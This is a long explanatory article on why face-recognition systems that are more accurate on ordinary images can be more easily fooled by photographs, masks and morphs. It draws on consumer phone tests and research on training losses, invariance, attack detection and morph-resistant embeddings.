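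TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) covers a similar set of tests by a body it calls the Consumers' Association. Of 133 phones tested since June 2023 and still on sale in July 2026, 92 (69%) failed, compared with 43% three years earlier. The two sets of tests probably share many models, so they are not fully independent.

The failure rate may have risen from 2023 to 2024 because the testers, who chose different phones each year, included more models without good PAD. The rise therefore doesn't show that recognisers became easier to fool as they became more accurate. The rate also fell in 2025, when there is no reason to think that recognisers had become less accurate.

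Phones that sense depth do much better. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face and uses them to map its shape. A flat print has the wrong shape, so the phone can reject it even if the recogniser would give it a very high score. Some of Honor's "Pro" phones also use 3D recognition. Most Android phones rely on an ordinary camera, and Speight found that most newly released phones still failed.

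There are alternatives to depth sensing. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 use a single camera with machine learning, and Speight describes them as secure enough for payments. Samsung's newer Galaxy S26 phones passed the photo test that the S25 phones had failed. Speight does not say what Samsung changed, but the company could have improved PAD, tightened the recogniser's threshold or done both.

A higher price does not guarantee protection either. The €1,250 Samsung S25 Ultra and the €750 OnePlus 15 both failed the tests that TechCentral.ie covers. A phone that passes a test with a flat print may still be fooled by a mask, because a mask has depth. In Erdogmus and Marcel's study of rigid masks, the masks fooled some recognisers that used only depth maps.

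### What a thief can do with a photo

Android sorts biometric unlocking into classes by security, including resistance to spoofing. Class 1 is for convenience, such as opening the home screen, and Class 3 is the strictest. Fairphone said in reply to the Which? findings that its face unlock is Class 1, so Android blocks financial apps from using it. Google requires Class 3 for contactless payments above £45, according to Biometric Update's *Native smartphone face biometrics can be spoofed, UK consumer groups freaks out*. Motorola phones also require a code after a restart or more than four hours without use, which limits the time a thief has to find a photo of the owner.

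These rules protect payments better than privacy. A thief who opens the home screen can still read messages, view photos and use the owner's email to reset passwords for other services. The attack needs no special equipment, and many people's photos are easy to find online.

The tests are good evidence that many phones have a practical weakness, but they give little indication of how often criminals exploit it, because they count phone models rather than thefts or phones in use. Speight also reports only whether a photo fooled each phone, not the number of attempts or the success rate. A phone that unlocks for one photo in 50 could therefore count as a failure, just like one that unlocks every time.

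### Why product tests cannot isolate accuracy

The consumer groups do not report how often each phone recognises its owner or rejects strangers, so their results cannot show whether more accurate phones are fooled more often. The more accurate phones might be fooled less often, the opposite of the pattern in recognisers tested alone, because a maker that spends more on its phones may add both a better recogniser and a depth sensor. The recogniser might still accept almost every photograph that reached it.

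The DHS tests measure accuracy, but on different images from those in the presentation attack detection (PAD) tests. Multiplying a matcher's false match rate by the share of attacks that PAD misses would badly understate the danger, because the false match rate is measured without attacks.

To isolate the effect of accuracy, a phone maker would need to install two recognisers of different accuracy in the same phone, keep the camera, PAD and retry rules unchanged, and test both versions with the same photographs. It would also need to record the recogniser's score and the PAD decision for each attempt, since good PAD would otherwise hide almost any difference between the recognisers. A consumer laboratory can usually see only whether the phone unlocks.

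## Why accuracy on ordinary images does not bring resistance

The causes of vulnerability are easier to see in how developers train recognisers than in finished products, where attack detection can hide how the recogniser treats a photograph. Developers train recognisers to tell people apart, and the usual method ignores whether a live person was in front of the camera. This explains why accurate recognisers accept photographs, but not why more accurate ones should accept more of them. The explanations that do predict such an increase differ on its cause.

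### What training rewards

During training, a network processes labelled images, and a formula called the loss measures its errors. The software then adjusts the network's parameters to make the loss smaller. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, used a loss that, for a single image, can be written as

$$L=\ln\Bigl(1+\sum_{j}e^{\,s\,[\cos\theta_j-\cos(\theta+m)]}\Bigr)$$

As before, θ is the angle between the image's embedding and the correct person's direction. The sum runs over everyone else in the training set, and θⱼ is the angle between the embedding and person *j*'s direction. The margin *m* is 0.5 radians, or about 29°. The scale *s* is 64, so small differences in angle can change the loss a lot. The loss is low when an embedding lies close to its own person's direction and far from everyone else's.

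Suppose the training set has 85,000 people, as one of Deng's did, and an image's embedding lies 60° from its own person's direction and 90° from all the others. The network already identifies this image correctly. Without the margin, the loss would be about one billionth, so training on the image would hardly change the network. The margin adds almost 29° to the 60° when the loss is calculated, which raises the loss to 9.8. The loss is practically zero again once the embedding is within 30° of the right direction. Training with a margin therefore keeps pulling a person's images together long after the network can identify them correctly.

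Training images of the same person differ in lighting, blur, pose, camera and compression. The loss has no term for any of these, so the network does best by discarding whatever varies between those images, as long as the person can still be distinguished from others.

The training loss has no term for liveness. If a photograph of a printed portrait of person A ended up in the training set under A's name, the label would be correct, and the loss would fall as the photograph's embedding moved closer to the direction that represents A. Some training sets probably contain such pictures, since developers collect faces from the web, where scans and pictures of posters are common. A network might still give prints and live faces different embeddings, but doing so would not lower the loss.

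The three networks in the 2017 comparison accepted more than nine in ten attacks, and all three predate ArcFace, so margin losses did not create this problem. A loss that depends only on identity, with or without a margin, does not train a network to check whether a face is live.

A recogniser can become more accurate by pulling each person's images together or by pushing different people apart. Deng and colleagues tested the two separately by adding extra terms to an ordinary loss. A term that only pulled each image towards the direction representing its person improved accuracy on two of the harder benchmarks, one of which pairs frontal with profile views. A term that only pushed these directions apart helped just slightly. Pulling a person's images together is likely to pull in photographs of that person presented to the camera, whereas pushing different people apart does not necessarily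 do so. But the experiment used one network design and no attacks, so it only weakly suggests that accuracy comes mainly from the kind of learning that helps an attacker.

### Ignoring the difference between a face and its picture

Mohammadi and colleagues concluded in 2017 that deep networks compensate for the differences between live faces and attacks. They based this on histograms of scores on the merged datasets, in which attack scores overlapped heavily with genuine scores for all five systems. The overlap was larger for the three networks than for inter-session variability (ISV) modelling or the commercial product, even though the networks separated genuine users from impostors better.

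At the equal error rate threshold on REPLAY-MOBILE, the two most accurate networks, LightCNN and FaceNet, accepted at least 99.8% of both prints and monitor replays. ISV accepted 87.2% of the prints and 96.8% of the replays, and VGG-Face accepted 91.0% and 99.7%. The kind of attack therefore affected the decisions of ISV and VGG-Face but made practically no difference to those of LightCNN and FaceNet. These two networks may still have given prints somewhat lower scores, but acceptance rates so close to 100% would hide that difference.

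*On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which noise, blur, altered contrast and covered parts of the face made deep recognisers less accurate. Changes in colour balance also reduced VGG-Face's accuracy. Printing a photograph and capturing it with a second camera can introduce several of these changes at once, so a network that copes with them better should, other things being equal, also give a printed photograph a higher match score. Because networks can tolerate these changes to different degrees, greater tolerance could cause vulnerability to rise with accuracy.

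### Too sensitive and too invariant

Much of the research on fooling neural networks is about a different failure, in which a network is too sensitive to changes that don't matter. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. Face recognisers have this weakness too. Singh and colleagues cite an attack that fooled leading networks more than 98% of the time by slightly shifting facial landmarks in digital images.

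With a presentation attack, the network is too invariant, because its output stays the same when something important has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, defined both failures by comparing a classifier *D* with an oracle *o*, such as a human judge, that always gives the right answer. If someone changes an input *x* into *x*\*, then

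$$\text{too sensitive:}\quad o(x^*)=o(x),\quad D(x^*)\neq D(x)$$

$$\text{too invariant:}\quad o(x^*)\neq o(x),\quad D(x^*)=D(x)$$

A face recogniser identifies whose face an image shows, so it is correct to label both person A's live face and a photograph of A as A. A system that controls a door lock must also determine whether A is at the camera, but the recogniser gives the same output in both cases. The same network can therefore label a photo album accurately and still unlock a door for someone holding up a photograph of A.

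Jacobsen and colleagues showed that a network with perfect accuracy can still be excessively invariant, meaning that it ignores changes that should alter its answer. They trained a network to tell which of two spheres in a 100-dimensional space a point came from. The spheres had radii of 1 and 10, and the network reached 100% accuracy. Yet the researchers could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer, although only the radius distinguishes the two classes.

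They found something similar with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They built a network that can run backwards, from its internal numbers to an image. Only some of those numbers affect the network's answer. They combined those numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and generated a new image. It looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to that of the ordinary networks it was compared with, so poor training does not explain the result.

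Jacobsen and colleagues base their explanation on cross-entropy, the standard loss on which ArcFace also builds. Training with this loss pushes a network to extract enough information to predict the label. If a few features are enough, nothing in the loss pushes the network to use the others, even when they also bear on the answer. Jacobsen and colleagues proposed a loss that discourages networks from leaving such information unused.

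That remedy would probably not help against photographs, because knowing that a face is live doesn't narrow down whose face it is. A network could use everything in the image that bears on identity and still ignore the edge of the paper. The remedy is more promising against masks and other approximate likenesses. The width of a nose does bear on identity, so a network that used more of this kind of detail could reject a mask that gets it wrong, without checking for liveness.

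### When fixing one failure worsens the other

Developers can make a network less sensitive by training it to keep its answer whenever the image changes by less than a chosen amount ε. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that this training can make the network ignore changes that should alter its answer. The amount by which pixel values change does not match what people see. A large change in brightness may leave a handwritten 3 looking like a 3, while a few extra pixels may turn it into a 5. If ε is small, harmless changes larger than ε can still fool the network. If ε is large enough to cover those changes, the network may also keep answering "3" when the digit has become a 5.

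Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by altering digits within a fixed limit and asking 40 people to read them. One network was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test digits if no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its answers matched the human readers' only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that a researcher had altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it covered changes that had turned one digit into another.

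Other defences had the same problem. When automatic alterations changed which digit people read, an ordinary network agreed with the readers 51% of the time, while five defended networks agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Training against larger changes reduced agreement.

There are good reasons to doubt that this result carries over simply to faces. If it did, hardening a recogniser against adversarial examples might make it accept more photographs. Tramèr and colleagues studied small changes to digits, whereas photographing a photograph changes far more than a few pixels. They also limited their result to a network's final classification, and noted that other researchers had found the opposite for the internal features of hardened networks. Face verification compares embeddings, which are internal features of this kind.

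Hardened networks tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. So even if hardening did make recognisers more vulnerable to photographs, this would not support the claim that vulnerability grows with accuracy.

### Does accuracy come at the cost of robustness?

Two papers from 2018 are often the starting point for the idea that accuracy and robustness conflict. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet networks and measured how much they had to change an image to produce a chosen wrong answer. Among six networks, the necessary change shrank as accuracy improved, roughly as

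$$d = 0.029\,\ln(\text{error rate}) + 0.062$$

where *d* is the largest change to any pixel. The formula gives 0.038 for AlexNet, which was 56.9% accurate, and 0.011 for NASNet, which was 82.7% accurate. Halving the error rate lowers *d* by about 0.02.

Su and colleagues chose the six networks because they had the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, so the curve describes the best trade-off available at the time, not what happens whenever a network becomes more accurate. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network, was only 59.1% accurate and still among the easiest to fool. Design mattered more than size, since networks of the same family were about equally robust.

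In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that there must be a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in a simple case. Each input has one strong feature, which agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features that each lean slightly towards that label. With 10,000 weak features, each leaning by 0.03 with a standard deviation of 1, their average predicts the label correctly 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label makes this prediction wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without this attack.

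More generally, if the strong feature is right with probability *p*, and a classifier has an ordinary error rate of at most δ, then its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When *p* is 0.95, a classifier that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data would not help, because the trade-off comes from the features.

These papers are now mainly of historical interest. The newest network that Su and colleagues tested dates from 2017, and later work has found that accuracy and robustness are not simply opposed. Still, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a comparison of 56 models, also reports that adversarial training (training a network on attacked images to harden it) lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

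If the 2018 trade-off between accuracy and robustness applied to photographs of faces, more accurate recognisers would reject more of them. According to that theory, accurate networks may depend on many weak details that a small change can upset. Printing and rephotographing a face would blur some of those details, which should lower the photograph's score. The presentation attack studies also suggest that accurate systems are less robust, but there the failure is that they accept photographs.

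### When accuracy carries over to changed images

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) is a better match and seems more reassuring. It compared how more than 3,000 models did on a standard test and on images from a different source, such as new photographs, later satellite images or wildlife pictures from other cameras. In most cases, the models that did better on the standard test also did better on the images from the different source.

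The relationship was nearly linear after a transformation that stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. For 1,060 models tested on a newly collected version of a standard image set, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as deep networks. Changing the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line but not off it.

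For a face recogniser, a printed photograph of person A is a changed image of the right person. Greater accuracy on changed images therefore means matching the photograph to A more often, which raises the attack acceptance rate. The link between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on changed ones is useful for sorting wildlife pictures, but in face recognition it predicts that a more accurate system will accept more attacks.

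The normal distributions of the earlier worked example produce the same kind of line. If λ is how far the average photograph scores along the way from a stranger to the real person, and the false match rate (FMR) fixes the threshold τ, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(A)=\lambda\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FNMR})-(1-\lambda)\,\tau$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the transformation that Miller and colleagues used. With λ at five-sixths and an FMR of 0.1%, recognisers that accept 90%, 99% and 99.9% of genuine users would accept 71%, 92% and 98% of photographs, respectively. The acceptance rate for photographs rises steeply at first, then levels off as it approaches 100%.

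Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue samples from the hospitals used in training scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. The pattern also failed under some artificial changes, such as added random noise. They studied classification rather than verification at a threshold, and they did not study faces, so it is an open question whether prints and screens behave like the new photographs or like the tissue samples.

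### Newer work on the same pattern

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels, combined with irrelevant features that a model can learn to rely on, can reverse the usual relationship, so that models that are more accurate on ordinary data do worse on changed data. Some face images from the web are labelled with the wrong name, which is one reason why Deng and colleagues used a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. Irrelevant features could include the style of picture in which a celebrity usually appears. A network that relied on such features might match ordinary web photographs very well and prints rather badly.

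The straight-line relationship may also come from mixing different kinds of examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the changed data for meaningful groups of images in which the relationship does not hold. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives an example with chest X-rays. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, even though their average results there looked good.

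*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and attributes the line to the choice of test data, because popular benchmarks leave out the changes that would hurt models relying on misleading cues. The presentation attack datasets could have a similar bias. They consist mostly of clear pictures that researchers made to fool recognisers, so they contain few cases where an accurate network would be expected to do worse.

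These findings suggest that pooling different kinds of attack could mislead researchers studying face recognition. In a dataset that mixed photos with masks, acceptance could rise with accuracy overall even if the most accurate recognisers accepted the fewest masks. Something like this may have happened with FaceNet, which accepted the most flat attacks and the fewest silicone masks of the three networks tested on both. Researchers would need to report how acceptance varies with accuracy for each kind of attack, and preferably for each kind of printer and screen.

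Accuracy might also help if more accurate networks were better at detecting unusual inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested this for image classifiers. On average, their ability to flag unfamiliar images rose with accuracy up to a point and then fell, and the results depended strongly on the training and the detection method. The study did not cover faces, but it gives little reason to expect that a more accurate recogniser will detect a photograph shown in place of a live face without being trained to do so.

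### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations by what each implies for photographs as recognisers improve. It uses λ again, with the threshold fixed by either FMR or the false non-match rate (FNMR).

| Explanation | λ for photographs | Attack acceptance at a fixed FMR | Attack acceptance at a fixed FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss ignores liveness | No particular change | High, with no particular trend | High, with no particular trend |
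| Better networks tolerate more changes | Rises towards 1 | Rises | Rises if λ rises fast enough |
| Better networks separate strangers more widely | Stays the same | Rises | Falls |
| Better networks use finer details | Falls | Depends on how fast λ falls | Falls |

The missing liveness term can explain why recognisers are vulnerable, but not why a network with 97% accuracy and one with 99.9% would differ in vulnerability, because both lack it. Growing tolerance and wider separation would both produce a rising trend at a fixed FMR, where most of the evidence for the trend comes from, but they have different implications for security. If tolerance is the cause, the outputs of better recognisers differ less between a photograph and a live person. If separation is the cause, the outputs differ at least as much as before, but the threshold is too low to make use of the difference.

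The evidence from the morph studies favours wider separation from impostors as the cause of higher morph acceptance. When researchers held the FNMR fixed, a newer recogniser accepted almost no morphs. MagFace accepted more morphs than the three other recognisers, yet it was the best of the four at telling morphs from genuine users. For photographs, the 2017 histograms suggest that both causes contributed, since the networks had more overlap between attacks and genuine users as well as wider separation from impostors.

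The 2017 acceptance rates allow another rough check. After Miller's transformation, the five systems' results at an FMR of 0.1% lie fairly close to a straight line, which explains about 94% of the variation. If λ were the same for every system, the line's slope would equal λ and so be less than 1. The actual slope is about 1.4, and steeper without ISV. This fits growing tolerance, in which λ rises with accuracy. But the slope could also be steep because attack scores varied less than genuine ones, and data from five systems and 47 people are too limited to decide between these explanations.

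The table leaves out the training images that LightCNN and FaceNet shared. If those images explain the trend, the trend should disappear among recognisers all trained on the same images.

One fairly inexpensive experiment would test most of these explanations. Miller and colleagues found that copies of a network saved at different stages of training fell on the same line as finished networks. Researchers could save copies of a face recogniser in the same way, so that the copies differ in accuracy but share a design and a training set. They could then show every copy the same people, live and in photographs, through the same camera, and publish the scores as well as the acceptance rates. A λ that rose from copy to copy would point to tolerance, and a constant λ with rising acceptance at a fixed FMR would point to separation. If neither λ nor acceptance changed once the copies were accurate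 enough to use, the missing liveness term would be a sufficient explanation.

Tolerance and accuracy would still increase together in such a series, so researchers could not tell which of them raises the photographs' scores. To find out, they would have to change what the network learns about photographs while keeping its accuracy on live faces the same.

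## Training recognition networks to notice attacks

Several groups have trained recognition networks to detect attacks, mostly to build better or more efficient detectors. If accuracy causes vulnerability, a network trained to detect photographs should become worse at recognising people. The best designs avoid that loss, but most of them leave the recogniser unchanged and detect attacks in another part of the network, so they are a less direct test of the idea than they seem.

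### Signs of an attack inside a recogniser

In 2019, George and colleagues turned LightCNN, one of the networks from the 2017 comparison, into an attack detector. Their cameras record greyscale, depth, near-infrared and thermal images of each face. A separate copy of LightCNN reduces each image to 256 numbers, and two small added layers use all 1,024 numbers to classify the face as live or an attack. The researchers left the greyscale copy unchanged so it could still recognise people.

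They recorded 72 people in 347 bona fide presentations and 1,332 attacks, which included prints, screens, masks, mannequin heads and joke glasses. They set the threshold to reject 1% of bona fide presentations in separate development data.

| Pictures used | Attacks missed | Live faces rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale only | 65.7% | 0% |
| Depth only | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| Near-infrared only | 5.0% | 0% |
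| Heat only | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| All four | 0.6% | 0% |

The greyscale result matters most here because it comes from an ordinary recognition embedding. Only the added layers were trained, and they missed two thirds of the attacks. A detector built on a general image network missed 17%, but it used colour pictures and rejected 5.7% of live faces. Ordinary pictures therefore contain signs of an attack, many of which LightCNN's embedding seems to have lost. However, some of those signs may have been in the colour, and George and colleagues did not tune their design for single channels.

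With all four kinds of picture, training only the added layers gave an average error (the mean of the rates of attacks missed and live faces rejected) of 1.4%. Also retraining LightCNN's first few layers, for every kind except greyscale, cut this to 0.3%. When the researchers retrained more than half of the network, it did no better than guessing, probably because they had too little data for so many parameters.

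They also trained the system with one kind of attack left out at a time, then tested it on that kind. It missed no prints, screens, paper masks or mannequin heads, and it missed only 0.6% of rigid masks and 5% of flexible ones. But it missed 84% of the joke glasses, which look much like ordinary glasses. Prints and screens are both flat, so a system that has a depth camera and has learned to reject one can easily reject the other. The good results on new attacks are mostly due to the extra sensors, which a phone with one ordinary camera doesn't have.

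Embeddings hold more information about approximate likenesses, so comparing two of them can expose make-up attacks and morphs. *Deep Face Representations for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2020) reports equal error rates below 3% for morphs. This comparison may not expose a photograph of the person being impersonated, because the identity is correct.

### One network for both jobs

*A Unified Model for Face Matching and Presentation Attack Detection* (Al-Refai and Nandakumar, 2023) uses one vision transformer for both tasks. The network cuts a picture into 196 patches and processes them in 12 blocks in turn. It keeps a list of numbers for each patch and one more, the class token, for the picture as a whole. The recogniser computes its embedding from the last block's class token.

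The researchers started with a network trained on general images and used the ArcFace loss to teach it to recognise 10,575 people. They tested it on LFW. For attacks, they used prints and screens from the SiW dataset, with 75 people in the test set.

Face training raised matching accuracy from 88.7% to 98.96%, but the average error of a simple attack classifier trained on the final class token rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. This is the most direct evidence so far that learning to recognise faces discards signs of an attack, since the network's design and the attack images stayed the same. The evidence comes from only one network, though, and an error of 5.3% means that much of the information survived.

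The fifth block kept more of it. A classifier on that block had an average error of 0.9% after face training. Al-Refai and Nandakumar therefore attached their detector to the fourth and fifth blocks and left the recogniser unchanged. They compared this design with several ways of running both tasks from the final class token.

| Training | Face matching accuracy | Attack detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
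| General images only | 88.70% | 98.74% |
| Face recognition, then a detector on the final token | 98.96% | 95.60% |
| Attack detection, then a recogniser on the final token | 66.18% | 99.79% |
| Both tasks at once, whole network | 78.78% | 98.89% |
| Face recognition, then a detector on the middle blocks | 98.96% | 99.12% |

Joint training needed pictures with both identity and attack labels, and the researchers had such pictures of only 72 people. A recogniser trained on so few people will be bad whether or not it also looks for attacks, so the poor matching in the fourth row is not proof that the two tasks conflict.

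Kunwar and Rattani (2025), in *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection*, found a similar result with a newer transformer. When they retrained the whole network to detect attacks, its matching accuracy fell from 99.4% to 95.0% on one set of faces and from 95.2% to 86.5% on another. The retraining no longer included recognition as a goal, so this drop doesn't prove that recognition and attack detection conflict either. When they froze the recogniser and attached a detector partway through it, matching accuracy did not change.

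Both successful designs leave the embedding unchanged, so the recogniser would give a photograph the same score as before, and the added detector has to stop it. Neither paper reports how often the recogniser accepts the attacks, which would show how much the system depends on the detector.

Joint training could make the recogniser easier to fool. *Learning Generalizable and Identity-Discriminative Representations for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2019) trained one network to recognise faces and detect attacks, and described the recognition features' reduced sensitivity to signs of an attack as an advantage. This helps the network identify the person in a photograph, but it also makes the recogniser more likely to accept the photograph if the detector misses it.

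### Adding liveness to the score

Resistance need not cost a recogniser any accuracy, provided that something can tell live faces from attacks. Suppose *a* and *b* are the embeddings of an enrolled live face and a probe, each of length 1. A detector sets ℓ to 1 if the probe looks live and −1 if it looks like an attack. Appending this verdict to the embedding, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1, gives a new similarity score:

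$$S=(1-w)\cos(a,b)+w\,\ell$$

With *w* at 0.4, a genuine user's score rises from 0.8 to 0.88, and a stranger's rises from 0.1 to 0.46. A photograph's score drops from 0.75 to 0.05, well below the stranger's score. Every live face's score changes by the same rule, so applying that rule to the threshold leaves the false match rate and the false non-match rate (FNMR) unchanged.

A system can therefore be accurate on live faces and still reject photographs. But if the detector mistakes 1% of genuine users for attacks, FNMR rises by up to one percentage point. The system also remains as vulnerable as before to any new kind of attack that the detector misses.

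### New attacks and separate detectors

Al-Refai and Nandakumar used another dataset to test new attacks, leaving one of eight kinds out of training each time. They compared their system with the separate transformer-based detector from Idiap's *Vision Transformers for Zero-shot Face Presentation Attack Detection*. The table gives average errors for some of the attacks, using the better of Al-Refai and Nandakumar's two classifiers.

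| Attack left out of training | Separate detector | Shared network before face training | Shared network after face training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen replay | 12.4% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| Paper mask | 2.3% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Rigid mask | 9.5% | 1.2% | 11.2% |
| Flexible mask | 2.6% | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| Make-up | 25.8% | 28.9% | 38.3% |
| Glasses | 15.9% | 25.9% | 31.7% |
| Mean of all eight | 9.2% | 8.4% | 13.4% |

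On average, the shared network was slightly better than the separate detector before face training and clearly worse afterwards. Errors rose for all eight attacks with both classifiers. So even in the middle blocks, learning to recognise faces made new attacks harder to detect. The size of the effect is uncertain, since Al-Refai and Nandakumar suspect that small samples caused some of the worst results.

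Kunwar and Rattani trained their detector on one collection of attacks and tested it on others. It was right 86.8% of the time on prints and screens from a newer version of SiW, and 79.1% of the time on MSU-MFSD. The second figure is weak because three quarters of the MSU-MFSD test images were attacks, so a detector that called everything an attack would have scored 75%.

Kunwar and Rattani's system averaged 80% accuracy on 12 kinds of physical attack absent from its training. Accuracy was 94% for silicone masks, 72% for make-up used to impersonate someone and 59% for paper glasses. They describe the system as equal to the best separate detectors, but their comparison on prints and screens includes a separate detector with 92.0% accuracy.

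The main advantage of a shared network is that it needs less computing. Kunwar and Rattani's detector adds about 1.2 million parameters to a recogniser with 97.5 million. For fingerprints, *ViT Unified* (2023) found that a joint model could compete with established software while using fewer parameters and less time, but so could a pair of separate transformers. For a door lock or a border gate, a second network is probably worth the extra computing if it catches more new attacks. Shared face models don't always include attack detection. *FaceXFormer* (Narayan, VS and colleagues, 2025) combines ten other face tasks in one network, including recognition and age estimation.

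### Worst-case morphs

Research on morphs comes closer to changing the recogniser itself. Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021), in *Worst-Case Morphs*, asked how good a morph could possibly be. For two photos with embeddings *z*₁ and *z*₂, they defined the worst case as the embedding whose larger distance to the two is as small as possible:

$$z^*=\arg\min_{z}\,\max\bigl[d(z,z_1),\,d(z,z_2)\bigr]$$

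If *d* is the angle between embeddings, *z*\* lies halfway between the two people's embeddings. Strangers' embeddings are typically about 90° apart, so *z*\* is about 45° from each, which is a cosine similarity of about 0.71.

*Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (Andrews, Tanay and Griffin, 2019) also attributes this vulnerability to the geometry of embeddings. A rough calculation shows how better recognition could make the vulnerability worse. Suppose the similarities between strangers are normally distributed around 0. If their standard deviation is 0.25, a false match rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 0.77, which the halfway point doesn't reach. A better recogniser might reduce the standard deviation to 0.1. The threshold could then fall to 0.31, which the halfway point easily exceeds.

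Real images can come close to this limit. Kelly and colleagues trained a network to turn an embedding halfway between those of two people into a picture that looks to human viewers like only one of them. They tested 506 pairs of similar-looking people, with thresholds that kept the false match rate below 0.1%. This network had access only to MobileFaceNet.

| Recogniser | Pixel-blended morphs accepted | Generative morphs accepted | Worst-case pictures accepted |
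|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | 97.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| VGG16 | 63.0% | 65.0% | 43.1% |
| ArcFace | 85.4% | 66.3% | 61.1% |

An attacker with a copy of the recogniser can therefore fool it every time, while one without a copy would do better with ordinary blending. The embeddings halfway between each pair matched both people with all three recognisers, so the lower rates for VGG16 and ArcFace reflect the difficulty of making an image that produces the halfway embedding. Accuracy does not explain the ranking well, because MobileFaceNet accepted more pixel-blended morphs than ArcFace although it is slightly less accurate on LFW.

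### Training recognisers on morphs

*Vulnerability of Face Recognition to Morphing*, Kelly's doctoral thesis at the University of Twente, concluded that recognisers that are better at telling ordinary faces apart are more vulnerable to morphs. Kelly calls this a trade-off but also attributes it to recognisers never being trained on morphs, which developers could change.

Adding morphs to the training data has helped only a little in some experiments. In *Improving Deep-Learning-based Face Recognition to Increase Robustness against Morphing Attacks*, Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2020) found that treating morphs like real images during training improved a recogniser, but that a significant improvement would take more work. Their tests included a type of morph left out of training, to check whether the network had only learned the traces of one morphing tool.

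*MorphGuard* (Medvedev and Gonçalves, 2025) reports figures for a recogniser before and after training on morphs. During training, the network has two output layers, and for a morph of A and B, one is trained to classify the image as A and the other as B. The loss is ArcFace's, with a smaller margin for morphs so that training pulls them less tightly towards the people in them.

The benefit was very small. With the threshold set to reject 1% of genuine users, the recogniser accepted between 81% and 89% of morphs before this training and between 82% and 87% afterwards. Acceptance fell for three of the six morphing methods and rose for the other three, never by more than two percentage points. It rose slightly for one of the two methods least similar to those used in training and fell slightly for the other.

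Ordinary accuracy hardly changed either. At a false match rate of 0.1%, FNMR went from 12.8% to 13.0% on LFW and from 27.7% to 30.5% on passport-style portraits. (Medvedev and Gonçalves's figures show that accuracy on the portraits fell, although they write that it improved.) These error rates are high for a modern network, so the experiment is a poor guide to what would happen with a leading one.

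Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues (2024), in *TetraLoss*, started with better recognisers: ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace. They kept each network unchanged and trained a small second network to convert its embeddings into new ones. For a person's reference photo *r*, another photo *p* of the same person, a photo *n* of a stranger and a morph *q* that contains the person, the loss is

$$L=\max\bigl\{d(r,p)+m-\min[d(r,n),\,d(r,q)],\;0\bigr\}$$

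Here *d* is the distance between embeddings and *m* is a margin. The loss falls when the person's own photos move closer together and when the stranger or the morph, whichever is closer, moves farther away. Ibsen and colleagues included strangers because training against morphs alone could damage ordinary recognition. They report that the new embeddings resisted morphs significantly better and still worked well for ordinary recognition. By contrast, the morph-resistant algorithm in NIST's test rejected one genuine user in nine.

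The result is evidence against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and resistance to morphs. Ibsen and colleagues think their method could also work for other attacks, including physical ones, but attacks with photographs would probably be harder to detect. The second network receives only the finished embedding, and George's greyscale test suggests that an embedding may keep too few signs of an attack for any later step to detect it. Developers might also have to change the recogniser's earlier training so that those signs reach the embedding.
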